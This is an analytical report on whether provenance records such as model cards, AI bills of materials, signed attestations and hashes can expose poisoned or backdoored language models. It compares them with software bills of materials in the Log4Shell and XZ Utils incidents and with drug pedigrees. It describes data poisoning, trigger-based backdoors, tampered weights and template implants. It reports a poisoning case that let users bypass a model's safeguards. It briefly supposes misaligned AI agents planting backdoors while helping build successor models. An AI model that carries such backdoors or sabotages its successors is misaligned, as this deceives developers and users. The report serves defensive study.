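# What provenance records can and cannot reveal about poisoned or backdoored models

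## Provenance records and the ways a model can be corrupted

A provenance record documents where a model, dataset or program came from, who handled it and how it was made. AI developers publish several kinds, from a page of plain documentation to a cryptographically signed account of a training run, and governments have begun to recommend them as a security measure. Most organisations that use a language model downloaded it or pay for access to it rather than training it themselves. Someone may have corrupted the model before it reached them, perhaps by planting bad text in the training data or by editing the finished file. Whether a record would expose the corruption depends heavily on when in the model's history it happened.

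### From raw text to a running model

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns one piece of text into the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers produce them. Developers first collect text, much of it from the open internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations start from a model that someone else has pretrained.

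The next stage is fine-tuning, a further round of training on smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as example answers to typical requests or human ratings of the model's replies. It turns the raw model into something a customer would want to use. The developer then releases the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, usually through a public hub such as Hugging Face.

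A downloaded model can be changed considerably before it is used. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the usual changes. A company may fine-tune the model again on its own documents, or train an adapter, a small add-on file that works properly only with the exact weights it was trained with. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, with no new training. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A quantized model is a different file and can give slightly different answers, but people often still call it by the original name.

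Engineers deploy a model's weights with other files. A tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes, and a prompt template supplies the fixed wording and markers around each user's message. Some deployments also include filters or a searchable store of documents. All of this relies on a large amount of ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that they depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages.

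### Four threats along the path

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. An outsider can do this without access to the developer's computers, because developers gather much of their data from public pages. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secretly modified models, calls this a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect. It has worked at least once outside the laboratory. According to the report, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it. It says that in 2025 users could exploit this to bypass the model's safeguards.

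A poisoner may want to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a pattern or a condition, such as signs that the code on the screen belongs to a government contractor. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Evaluators have no similarly easy way to find a trigger they don't know about.

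Someone inside the training process can also plant a backdoor, and is more likely to succeed than an outsider. This might be an employee, an intruder using an employee's account, or an outside firm that does the fine-tuning. Insiders can study the developer's filters and write data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web text, because they expect attackers to come from outside. They include misaligned AI agents among the possible culprits, since developers already use models to help build the next ones. Even if an insider uses the same technique as an outsider, the difference matters a great deal for provenance, because the insider may help write the records.

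After release, the danger is tampered weights, meaning model parameters that someone other than the developer has changed after training. The attacker can edit the file directly, or prepare a poisoned copy elsewhere and swap it for the real one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across national borders, which makes it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor. Such tampering is hard to police because changing other people's weights is also normal and legitimate. A file that differs from the developer's original may well be an honest fine-tune or quantized copy. It becomes a problem when an altered copy circulates under the original's name, or when the person who altered it hides what they did.

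The remaining threat leaves the weights unchanged. An attacker alters the prompt template, the tokenizer, a plugin or a configuration file, and the system misbehaves even though the model is exactly what the developer released. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that inspecting the weights will not find this kind of implant, and says that the tokenizer, templates and runtime software need their own cryptographic identities. In a cruder version that researchers disclosed in February 2024, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face carried code that ran on any machine that loaded them, regardless of what the models had learned in training.

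### The kinds of record

The oldest and loosest records are documents that people write for other people. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how its makers collected it and which biases they know of. A model card describes a model's intended use, performance and limitations.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, sets out what one should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with partner agencies from several countries, and compares it to a list of ingredients. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the list to models, training datasets and their sources. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its own minimum contents in *Software Bill of Materials for AI*. They include the model's producer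 and ancestry, a fingerprint of the model file and, for each dataset, its origin and how its makers collected and labelled it. The guidance is voluntary, and the group acknowledges that such a list is not sufficient by itself and has to feed into other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures appear in nearly every other kind of provenance record. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. Anyone who downloads a model can compute its hash and compare it with the one the developer published and signed.

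An attestation is a provenance record signed by a named party or machine, so others can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. A build attestation covers the step that turns source code into a finished program, and a training attestation covers the run that turns data into weights. Keeping the record during training matters a great deal because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can reconstruct the history of a training run afterwards, whereas an engineer can in principle regenerate a program's build log by building it again.

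Lineage, finally, is the history of how a model was derived from others by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. It is often complicated, because a merged model has several parents and a distilled one inherits from both its teacher and the dataset used to query the teacher. Model cards and bills of materials each describe one item, and Cesarano and Monperrus criticize them for not linking into a searchable graph. They also cite a survey of Hugging Face by Jiang and colleagues, which found that provenance information was widely incomplete and rarely signed.

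### Detection, scoping and traceback

The batch code on a jar of peanut butter can't show whether the jar contains salmonella. It takes a laboratory test or a run of sick customers to discover that. Once the contamination is known, shops can use the code to pull every jar from the bad batch and leave the others on sale, and the factory can trace the batch to a date, a roasting line and a supplier of nuts.

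Detection, scoping and traceback are separate jobs. Detection is learning that something is wrong. Scoping is finding everything affected by a known fault, as shops do with a batch code. Traceback is working back from a fault to the step, party or data that caused it. A record that is useless for detection can still be well worth keeping for scoping and traceback.

The batch code can expose a fake jar if the factory never issued that code. Similarly, a provenance record can expose a mismatch between a model and its description. If a stranger alters the weights after release, they will not match the hash that the developer published. But the record can't expose poisoned text that the developer did collect and train on, because that text matches its description. This is the sense in which *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that model cards, bills of materials,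 signatures and similar measures improve transparency without establishing that a model behaves safely. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists as a misconception the idea that recording a model's data provenance on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy.

The case of LAION-5B shows why scoping matters. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in this collection of five billion image-text pairs, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that developers retire the models trained on it and stop distributing them where feasible. But nobody could identify all of these models. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Lineage records could have made that connection just by naming the dataset, without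 detecting the abuse material.

Once a model's weights are public, even a full list of affected models and users does not let a developer reliably recall it. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than three million downloads a month. When OpenAI found a fault in a model that it ran on its own servers, it went back to an earlier version, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using the copies of gpt-oss-120b that they already hold. A full list would still be useful because it would let a developer warn people.

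Tracing damage back to specific training data matters for repair. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that nobody can check a model's weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. A developer who knows which data caused the damage can at least leave it out of the next training run.

### Who wrote it, and what if they were wrong?

It is worth asking who wrote each provenance record and what the record would look like if that person were lying or deceived.

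CISA distinguishes the author of a bill of materials from the producer of the software, because a customer or security firm may draw up the list for a program that somebody else made. A signature shows who signed the list and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the list is right. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters that need different assurances, and leaves them outside its minimum elements. It does ask authors to mark every gap as either unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

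A provenance record cannot reveal an attack that leaves the record unchanged. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises the danger that an attacker could take over a respected website that a dataset draws on, and calls for ways to notice such a hijacking. An honest datasheet writer who doesn't know about the takeover will list the same website as before, and the entry will be true. Cesarano and Monperrus describe another case, in which an attacker controls the computers that do the training. The backdoored model still has a valid chain of attestations, because the system that signs for the training run is signing for a run that did take place.

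A hash can reveal tampering after release if an honest developer, not the attacker, published it before the model was altered. The attacker cannot produce an altered file that matches the published hash. This check only works if users compare the hash, and it only covers the files that were hashed.

### Why software and medicines are useful comparisons

The software and drug industries have kept provenance records for longer than the AI industry has, and their products also reach users through long chains of firms that mostly do not know one another. CISA notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. In the late 1980s, Congress wrote drug pedigrees into American law for prescription drugs. A pedigree records each change of ownership of a drug between manufacturer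 and pharmacy. Both industries have also had failures to learn from, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component that came to light in December 2021, and counterfeit medicines that travelled with forged papers. AI models have much less of this history, so the older systems are the best available evidence on whether provenance records help when something goes wrong.

Unlike drugs and software, models cannot be dependably tested to check whether their records are true, so a suspicious user may have little besides the records to go on. A chemist can analyse a tablet, and a programmer can read a program's source code or, for some software, rebuild it and check that the result is identical bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that reading a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave, and that repeating a training run on the same machines gives different weights,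 because small variations in the order of calculations compound over millions of steps. Some scanners look for backdoors in weights, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rates them as promising but incomplete. A complete scanner may be impossible. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites constructions of backdoors that are provably undetectable from the weights, given certain assumptions about which computations are hard.

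## Software bills of materials: did component lists speed up incident response?

A security notice usually names a faulty component and its affected versions, so anyone with a software bill of materials (SBOM) can search it for that name and version. *Guidance on Introduction of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Software Management* (2024), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), illustrates this with an imaginary supply chain. Mr C writes a compression engine, Company B builds it into a browser, and Company A builds the browser into an application. If version 3.1 of the engine turns out to be unsafe, Company A's customers are running it, even though they have probably never heard of Mr C.

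Without SBOMs, customers have to wait while Company B investigates and warns Company A, which then investigates and warns them. If each firm takes a week, the customers find out after two weeks. With SBOMs, everyone can search on the first day. They may still have to wait for a repaired version, since Company A can't ship a safe application until it has a safe browser. In the meantime, they can disconnect the affected machines or watch them more closely.

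The search works only if four conditions hold. Someone must have published a notice about the flaw. The SBOM must include the component, even if it sits several layers down. The name and version in the SBOM must match those in the notice. And somebody has to run the search. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the search would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

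### Log4Shell

Log4j is free software that Java programs use to log their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j fetch data from other servers while it wrote a log entry. For eight years nobody noticed that an attacker who could get the right text into a log could make the machine download and run hostile code. This flaw became known as Log4Shell.

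The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up the Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to study major security incidents, and this was its first case. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before Apache released its fix. One technology company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable systems in less than two hours, and five days later the internet company Cloudflare counted 400 attempted attacks a second.

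Log4Shell is a good test of SBOMs because much of the difficulty was finding the affected software. By mid-December almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j, and it was hidden inside many commercial products. Apache had no list of users. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Researchers also kept finding flaws, and Apache released four upgrades in under three weeks. A team that had found and upgraded its copies had to search again for a new version number, which should have taken almost no effort with a searchable SBOM.

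The Board engaged with nearly 80 organisations and individuals through interviews and written requests, but its finding about SBOMs is based only on groups representing organisations that were using SBOMs at the time. None reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board doesn't say how many SBOM users those groups represented.

Press coverage overstated the Board's finding. FedScoop's *DHS board* reported that none of the nearly 80 organisations had used software inventories to find vulnerable copies. The Board never claimed that, and it gives no sign of having asked them all. Its published list of contacts marks nine as having declined or not answered, including Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components and might have had relevant information.

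The Board blamed the quality of the SBOMs. Producers described the same fields differently, some lists left out component versions, and the variation made searches hard to automate. A missing version number would have been especially damaging because Log4j was so widely used, and responders urgently needed to know which release each system had.

The Board found that organisations coped best if they already understood where they used Log4j and had the staff and established procedures to track their computers and software, judge the risk and mobilise people. They searched with vulnerability scanners, monitoring software on individual machines, and scripts they wrote themselves or got from vendors. Some had their penetration testers probe systems by hand. Israel's cyber directorate combined scanning with a database of system configurations and data from internet providers.

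CISA also published a list of affected products four days after the disclosure. Dutch officials and an independent researcher helped start it, and many others contributed. It was roughly the lookup table that SBOMs were supposed to make possible, but people had to compile it by hand during the emergency.

The Board's evidence gives no reason to doubt the value of knowing what is in one's software. Organisations that knew did better, though they had apparently learned it by means other than SBOMs. The Board still recommended that developers ship SBOMs with their products, and it expected the tools to improve.

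No data exist on whether SBOM users suffered less damage. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure. It also found that many organisations did not record exploitation of Log4j, and no central register of breaches existed.

### A more favourable account

Three years later, CISA and partners from 14 other countries gave a very different impression in *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025). A short passage on Log4Shell says that organisations without SBOMs were often stuck with slow manual searches, while those with SBOMs could report a "relatively straightforward and efficient response".

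This would be important evidence if the document supported it, but CISA and its partners don't name any such organisation, say how many there were, give response times or cite a source. The document's three references cover a format for security notices, a framework for secure development, and a format for stating whether a flaw affects a product. Some of the passage also predates 2025. Its opening follows a column on Log4Shell almost word for word, from guidance that METI, one of the co-authors, had published a year earlier.

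The two accounts could both be true. The Board had 90 days and spoke to representatives, so it could easily have missed a company that quickly searched its SBOMs and told nobody. CISA and its partners may have heard from such companies later. But until somebody documents those cases, the Board's finding deserves more weight, because the Board described whom it asked and what they answered, while the 2025 guidance offers only an assertion from agencies that want more organisations to adopt SBOMs.

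### Incomplete lists and mismatched names

SBOM tools have had time to improve since Log4Shell in 2021. The best recent test of their accuracy is *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026), which ran two popular SBOM generators, Syft and Trivy, on 2,414 open-source repositories written in Python, Rust, Ruby or PHP.

The results depended on which file the generators read. A project file lists the components a developer asked for, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file records the exact version of every component to be installed, including those that other components depend on. For gym, a widely used AI training library from OpenAI, the project file listed 15 components, and the generators found only five. After the researchers produced a lock file, both generators listed the same 32 components.

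Across the whole collection, SBOMs made from lock files matched those files perfectly, on roughly 270,000 components. Because the lock files were both the input and the reference for checking the output, the test shows that the generators can copy a lock file faithfully, but not that the lock file matches what is running on a particular machine. Shimamoto, Uekawa and colleagues warn in *WIP*, a 2026 workshop paper on connected devices, that when an SBOM and the device disagree, searches miss real flaws and raise false alarms.

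Only 741 of the 2,414 repositories came with a lock file. Zhou and colleagues generated another 1,195 automatically, but while 96% of attempts worked for Rust, only 19% worked for Python. The low rate for Python matters here because it is the usual language for AI work. The researchers think most of the Python failures happened because they used a single installer, and that developers could avoid them by choosing a tool that suits each project.

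Even a complete list is useless if the names don't match. NTIA's *Software Component Transparency* (2019) describes a hospital trial that ended in 2019, where this problem was already obvious. NTIA, a US Department of Commerce agency, had brought manufacturers and hospitals together to try out SBOMs. Abbott, Philips and Siemens Healthineers each wrote lists for one or two devices, and four hospital organisations, including the Mayo Clinic and NewYork-Presbyterian, tried to use them.

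The manufacturers had no authoritative source for component names, so they used whatever seemed reasonable. The hospitals had to match many of the names to the public vulnerability database by hand, and some hospitals did this more successfully than others. No manufacturer specified which components depended on which. The hospitals also noted that they could not check whether the lists were complete or correct, and accepted them as they were.

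According to NTIA, participants added two standard kinds of identifier in a second phase of the trial, but did not get as far as including a hash of each component. The omission matters for detecting tampering, because an altered copy can carry the same name and version as the original.

Matching is still a problem. In ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 58% of respondents rated it quite a large or an extreme barrier to using SBOMs more widely.

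### Too many alarms

A search can also fail by returning too many results. Zhou and colleagues ran their accurate SBOMs through two vulnerability scanners, which compare each component's version with databases of known flaws. Each scanner reported more than 5,500 vulnerabilities across nearly 500 repositories.

The researchers then checked 16 repositories by hand, four in each language, mostly with a typical number of reported flaws. The scanners had raised 113 alerts, of which the researchers could confirm only nine. The other 104, or 92.0%, were false alarms by their definition, usually because the program never used the part of the component that contained the flaw. One Ruby project accounted for ten alerts about a large general-purpose library. Nearly all of these concerned attacks over the web, but the project used only a small, unrelated part of the library. Twelve of the 16 repositories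 had no confirmed vulnerability.

Zhou and colleagues next filtered out alerts where nothing called the vulnerable functions, which they report removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Their counts put the reduction at about 68%, since total alerts fell from 113 to 42 and those for all nine real flaws remained. Nearly four in five of the remaining alerts were still false. The filter is also hard to automate for most languages, because public vulnerability notices rarely name the faulty functions in machine-readable form. The Go vulnerability database does name them this way, and a simple automatic filter cut the alerts on 12 Go projects from 121 to 31.

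The 92.0% figure comes from 16 repositories and describes everyday scanning, where a developer faces a long list of mostly minor warnings. It doesn't measure how often SBOM searches mislead people during an emergency. In the first hours of an incident like Log4Shell, a security team wants to know which systems contain the component, and can work out later which ones are exploitable. By that standard, most of the 104 "false" alerts were correct, because the component was there.

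A filter based on function calls could even do harm in such a case. Programs wrote ordinary log entries, and Log4j itself invoked the faulty feature when the text contained a certain pattern. An analysis that looked only for direct references to that feature might have marked many vulnerable programs as safe. Zhou and colleagues did not test Java, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't cover code loaded while a program is running.

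False alarms affect emergency response less directly. People who get ten useless warnings for every real one learn to ignore warnings, and in a crisis they are unlikely to turn first to an SBOM system they already distrust.

### Making lists and using them

An organisation may have SBOMs but never search them. METI cites a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations from the third quarter of 2021, just before Log4Shell, in which 48% said they had deployed SBOMs. The Foundation expected this to reach 88% by 2023. If nearly half of organisations had SBOMs that December, scarcity alone does not easily explain the silence the Board encountered.

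ENISA's survey suggests that organisations with SBOMs may make little use of them. The survey received 334 responses at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of them from organisations with more than 250 staff. Only 9% described their adoption as mature and fully automated, while 25% had adopted SBOMs broadly in their products and 44% were still running pilots or using them in a limited way. The gap between producing SBOMs and using them was moderate for 44% of respondents and significant for 23%, and only 7% had closed it. Many couldn't say whether or how their organisation used SBOMs.

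SBOM sharing between companies is worse. When these organisations buy ready-made software, 39% never receive an SBOM for it, 39% rarely do, and just 2% always do. The SBOMs they receive are often too shallow. Among respondents, 24% need one that covers every layer of components, but 14% get one.

ENISA's respondents, mainly companies directly affected by a new European law, gave opinions and self-assessments. ENISA did not measure response times. The respondents see the main value of SBOMs as reducing risk and avoiding cost, and they may well be right, but their belief is not evidence that SBOMs work.

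### Is there any evidence that they save time?

The most concrete evidence in favour comes from a trial that Japan's METI ran in its 2022 financial year on dental CT scanner software with about 80 components. The trial compared using an SBOM tool to manage vulnerabilities with doing it by hand, which meant identifying each component and looking it up in a public database. Using the tool took about 30% as much work, including the time staff needed to set it up and learn it.

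METI compared two ways of handling the same product, so the result can't be explained by better-run companies choosing SBOMs. But the study covered only one device and left out the price of the tool. It also left out the work of repairing and reporting flaws, on the grounds that an SBOM makes little difference to that work. And it measured hours of labour rather than how long it takes a hospital to learn that it is exposed, which also depends on how many people share the work.

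The American hospital trial was meant to show that hospitals could use SBOMs, and it did. NTIA reports that all the hospitals could quickly identify components with known vulnerabilities once they had loaded the lists into their own tools. But NTIA gives no figure for "quickly", and no hospital did the same job without an SBOM for comparison.

Sonatype has published a comparison in which projects with SBOMs repaired flaws faster than projects without them. The company sells products in this area, but selection is a more serious problem with the comparison. A team that keeps an SBOM probably also updates its components regularly, runs automated tests and has somebody whose job is security. Such a team would repair flaws faster even without SBOMs. The Board's account of Log4Shell supports this explanation, since well-organised teams did better without help from SBOMs.

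None of this evidence compares emergency response times against a fair control group, and no study that does so seems to exist. One would not be especially hard to design. Researchers could recruit several large organisations and randomly choose which departments get searchable SBOMs, while the other departments keep their usual inventories and scanners. The control group should have those tools because they worked for Log4Shell, and a comparison with nothing at all would overstate the benefit of SBOMs.

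The researchers would then place a harmless marked component in a range of systems, sometimes several layers deep, and later, without warning, announce an imaginary flaw in it. Since they would know where every copy was, they could record how long each department took to find half of the copies and then nearly all of them, how many it missed, and how many false leads it followed. They would time the search separately from the repair, which depends mostly on when a supplier releases a fix. They should repeat the exercise a week later with a second version number, as happened with Log4j, because a stored list should help most in a repeat search.

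Until someone runs a test like this, it is reasonable to believe that a good SBOM saves work when a team has to look up many components, but no one has proven that SBOMs have sped up the response to a real incident.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Log4Shell was an accident, but someone planted the XZ Utils flaw on purpose, which makes it closer to the attacks that worry AI developers. XZ Utils is a compression library found in most Linux systems. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan won the trust of its overworked maintainer, gained the right to publish releases, and hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines.

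Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed in March 2024 that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He investigated, found the backdoor and announced it on 29 March, before most of the widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted the bad releases.

An SBOM for an infected machine would have accurately listed XZ Utils 5.6.1 from the genuine project, because the attacker had become a legitimate supplier. Nobody could have learned anything alarming from that entry on 28 March. Freund announced the backdoor the next day, and the entry was then what a security team needed to find affected machines. The search was about as easy as an SBOM search can get, since only two versions of one component were affected.

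Nobody seems to have published response times, so it is unknown whether SBOM users found their copies faster. Any advantage may have been small, because the bad versions had reached relatively few systems and an administrator can find the installed version on an ordinary Linux machine with one short command. SBOMs would have helped more with sealed devices and with software that a supplier delivers as a finished package.

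Part of the malicious code was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository. A list of names and versions can't reveal such a mismatch, though signed build records are meant to help with it.

Similarly, an AI bill of materials can accurately name a poisoned dataset, but that doesn't help until someone discovers the poison. There may also be no version number to search for, and "some pages on this website were malicious between March and May" is much harder to search for than "XZ Utils 5.6.1".

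### What the law requires

Governments have required SBOMs without waiting for proof that they speed up incident response. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, applies in full from December 2027. According to ENISA's summary, manufacturers must use a common machine-readable format and keep the SBOM up to date. In the United States, by contrast, the White House budget office in January 2026 withdrew the rule that had made software suppliers to federal agencies sign a standard declaration of secure development practices, and it left each agency to decide what to ask for. Keysight, which sells testing products, notes in *Turning SBOMs into Real Risk Reduction in Healthcare* that a US statute still requires makers of connected medical devices to provide a machine-readable SBOM.

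The European rule has two gaps that would have mattered during Log4Shell. First, an SBOM need only cover a product's top-level components, and Log4j was usually nested inside another component, so a manufacturer's SBOM could comply with the law without listing it. Second, manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. A hospital or bank that wants to run its own search therefore has to get the list by contract, and only 10% of the organisations in ENISA's survey required SBOMs in their supplier contracts.

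## Drug pedigrees: what ownership records did for recalls and counterfeits

American drug wholesalers must give buyers a pedigree with the goods, whereas European software makers may keep their SBOMs from customers. The current drug rules come from the Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), which Congress passed in November 2013, and cover most finished prescription medicines from manufacturer to pharmacy.

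The pedigree Congress designed has three parts, none of which reports a test of the drug's contents. HHS OIG's *Ownership—But Not Physical Movement—of Selected Drugs Can Be Traced* (2020), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, describes all three. The transaction information lists the drug, its lot number, the quantity, the date, and the names and addresses of the buyer and seller. The transaction history gives the same details for every earlier sale, back to the manufacturer. In the transaction statement, the seller declares that it is authorised to trade, that it bought from an authorised firm, and that it has not knowingly shipped a suspect product or falsified the papers.

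The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand these records during a recall or an investigation. Manufacturers and wholesalers generally have one business day to answer, and pharmacies have two.

### From lots to single packages

At first the law required records only by lot, or manufacturing batch. Many bottles can share a lot number, so a lot-level pedigree cannot distinguish a genuine bottle from a fake with the same number on its label. The law therefore set a ten-year deadline for recording individual packages. Each package now has a barcode containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date.

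The package-level rules took effect on 27 November 2023, according to *A Refill on Relief*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. They made the records more precise, but the duty to pass on the full transaction history lapsed the same day. A seller now sends electronic details of only its own sale, so a pharmacist sees less of a drug's past than before. An investigator who wants the whole chain has to ask each firm in turn.

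A pharmacist who doubts a package, perhaps because the seal looks wrong, must set it aside and investigate. The investigation includes sending the barcode details to the manufacturer, which checks whether it issued that serial number for that product and lot. If there is credible evidence that the package is counterfeit, stolen or diverted, the pharmacy must keep it off the shelf and notify the FDA and its trading partners.

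This check catches invented serial numbers but is much weaker against copied ones, because American pharmacies don't have to cancel a serial number when they dispense the package. If someone refills an empty genuine bottle, its number is still valid.

Many firms were not ready in 2023, and the FDA repeatedly gave them more time. According to NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, exemptions for firms that had set up electronic connections with their trading partners ended in May 2025 for manufacturers, in August for wholesalers and in November for larger pharmacies. Small pharmacies, those whose owner employs no more than 25 pharmacists and qualified technicians, are still exempt. In August 2026 the FDA extended their deadline by a year, to 27 November 2027 (*Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*).

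The FDA is surveying these businesses on whether they can manage package-level tracing. *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), from the independent pharmacists' association NCPA, reports more than 500 responses. Small pharmacies must already buy only from authorised sellers, investigate suspect products and keep access to their transaction data.

### Following 44 drugs back to the factory

HHS OIG tested whether an investigator could use these records, under the older lot-level rules, to trace drugs from a pharmacy back to the manufacturer. To look for problems, it deliberately chose ten drugs that were expensive, in high demand or known targets of thieves and counterfeiters, such as Humira and the HIV medicine Truvada.

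They then scored independent pharmacies on how often they seemed to dispense dangerous combinations of drugs, because such pharmacies might neglect other safeguards too. For each drug, they took the 20 pharmacies with the worst scores, picked a random Medicare claim from each, and first asked the four worst for their records. The final sample was 44 drugs from 44 pharmacies, all billed between January and May 2018.

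The investigators asked each pharmacy, wholesaler and manufacturer for its own copy of the papers and compared the copies. The drug's name, product code, lot number and number of containers had to match, as did the names and addresses of the buyer and seller. All these details matched for 37 of the 44 drugs.

Most of the seven failures were clerical. For four packages of Humira, the manufacturer had left out the wholesaler's street address. Two more failures involved packages of Spiriva, an inhaled medicine. For at least one of them, the manufacturer recorded a quantity of 64 and the wholesaler recorded 32, probably because the manufacturer counted individual containers and the wholesaler counted the cases they came in. In the seventh failure, a wholesaler refused to produce any papers for Abilify because it found complying with the law too time-consuming.

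Only the refusal stopped the investigators completely. According to an appendix to the study, they traced 43 of the 44 drugs, apparently because only the refusal counted as a failure. The stricter count is also useful because a wrong address can delay an inspector in an emergency, and a wrong quantity can leave bad packages unaccounted for.

The test was easier than it sounds in two other ways. Only five of the 44 drugs had passed through more than one wholesaler, whereas counterfeiters often add extra firms to hide where a drug came from. The investigators also replaced pharmacies that didn't respond. Of the 55 they contacted, nine never sent papers or answered follow-up messages. Counting those nine as failures would lower the success rate from 84% to about 70% (37 of 53).

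Physical movement was harder to follow. For 21 of the 44 drugs, the papers did not show everywhere the package had been. In 19 cases, they lacked a shipping address for at least one owner, often because the firm had given its headquarters or billing address instead. In seven cases, including five of those 19, they omitted a logistics company that had stored or transported the drug.

None of these omissions broke the law, which requires a record of who owned a drug but not of who held it. But a drug can spoil, or a thief can swap it, in a warehouse whose operator never owned it. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to require this information. Its web page on the study lists the recommendation as closed in March 2023 with an "acceptable alternative", not as implemented.

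### Records that nobody read

A pedigree can expose a forgery only if somebody looks at it. For an earlier study, *Drug Supply Chain Security* (2018), HHS OIG staff interviewed 40 pharmacies (15 independents, 15 chains and 10 hospitals) between December 2016 and February 2017 and asked for examples of the records they received. The sample was not representative, and the staff did not verify the answers.

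All 40 had received at least some tracing information, and 26 had received everything the law required. The gaps at the other 14 were mostly small, such as a missing dosage form, but six lacked the seller's signed-off transaction statement. Two independent pharmacies had never heard of the law.

Of the 25 pharmacies that never reviewed the records, 13 had incomplete ones, compared with only one of the other 15. All four pharmacies that always reviewed the records had complete ones. Reviewing the records may have prompted pharmacies to demand missing information, or those that did so may have been better run. The law does not explicitly require pharmacies to review the records, though it forbids accepting a drug without them.

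Independent pharmacies also told the interviewers that they relied on their suppliers to store the records, usually on the website where they ordered their drugs. This is convenient, but it means the supplier keeps the records a pharmacy would need to check on it. A dishonest wholesaler could change them later, and the pharmacy would have nothing to compare them with.

### The counterfeit HIV medicines

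In August 2020 a patient returned a bottle of Biktarvy, an HIV medicine made by Gilead Sciences, to a California pharmacy because it contained the wrong pills. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. More complaints followed. Many of the counterfeits that Gilead tested contained quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and one patient later testified that he took it and lost consciousness for 24 hours.

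The most detailed account is Gilead's *Second Amended Complaint* (2021), filed in a federal court in New York. It contains one side's allegations, but a criminal trial later supported the main ones. In October 2025 a jury convicted Safe Chain's owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, of offences that included conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documentation. According to *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, a statement from the US Attorney's Office in southern Florida, they had bought more than 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV drugs for $92.8 million. Suppliers had bought many of these drugs from patients. The brothers received 18 and 20 years in prison in March 2026, and the Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeits, lists the case as under appeal.

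Gilead says the counterfeiters took genuine Gilead bottles, replaced the contents with other tablets and glued on imitation foil seals. They couldn't sell the bottles without pedigrees, so they made those up too. Each false pedigree began with a sale by Gilead that had never happened.

Some forged pedigrees were poor enough that anyone who read them carefully had reason to stop the sale. Gilead sold its HIV medicines to only 16 authorised distributors in the United States and published their names, yet many pedigrees showed a first sale to a company not on the list. Others showed the same drug arriving in several states on the same day, or leaving a wholesaler before it had arrived there.

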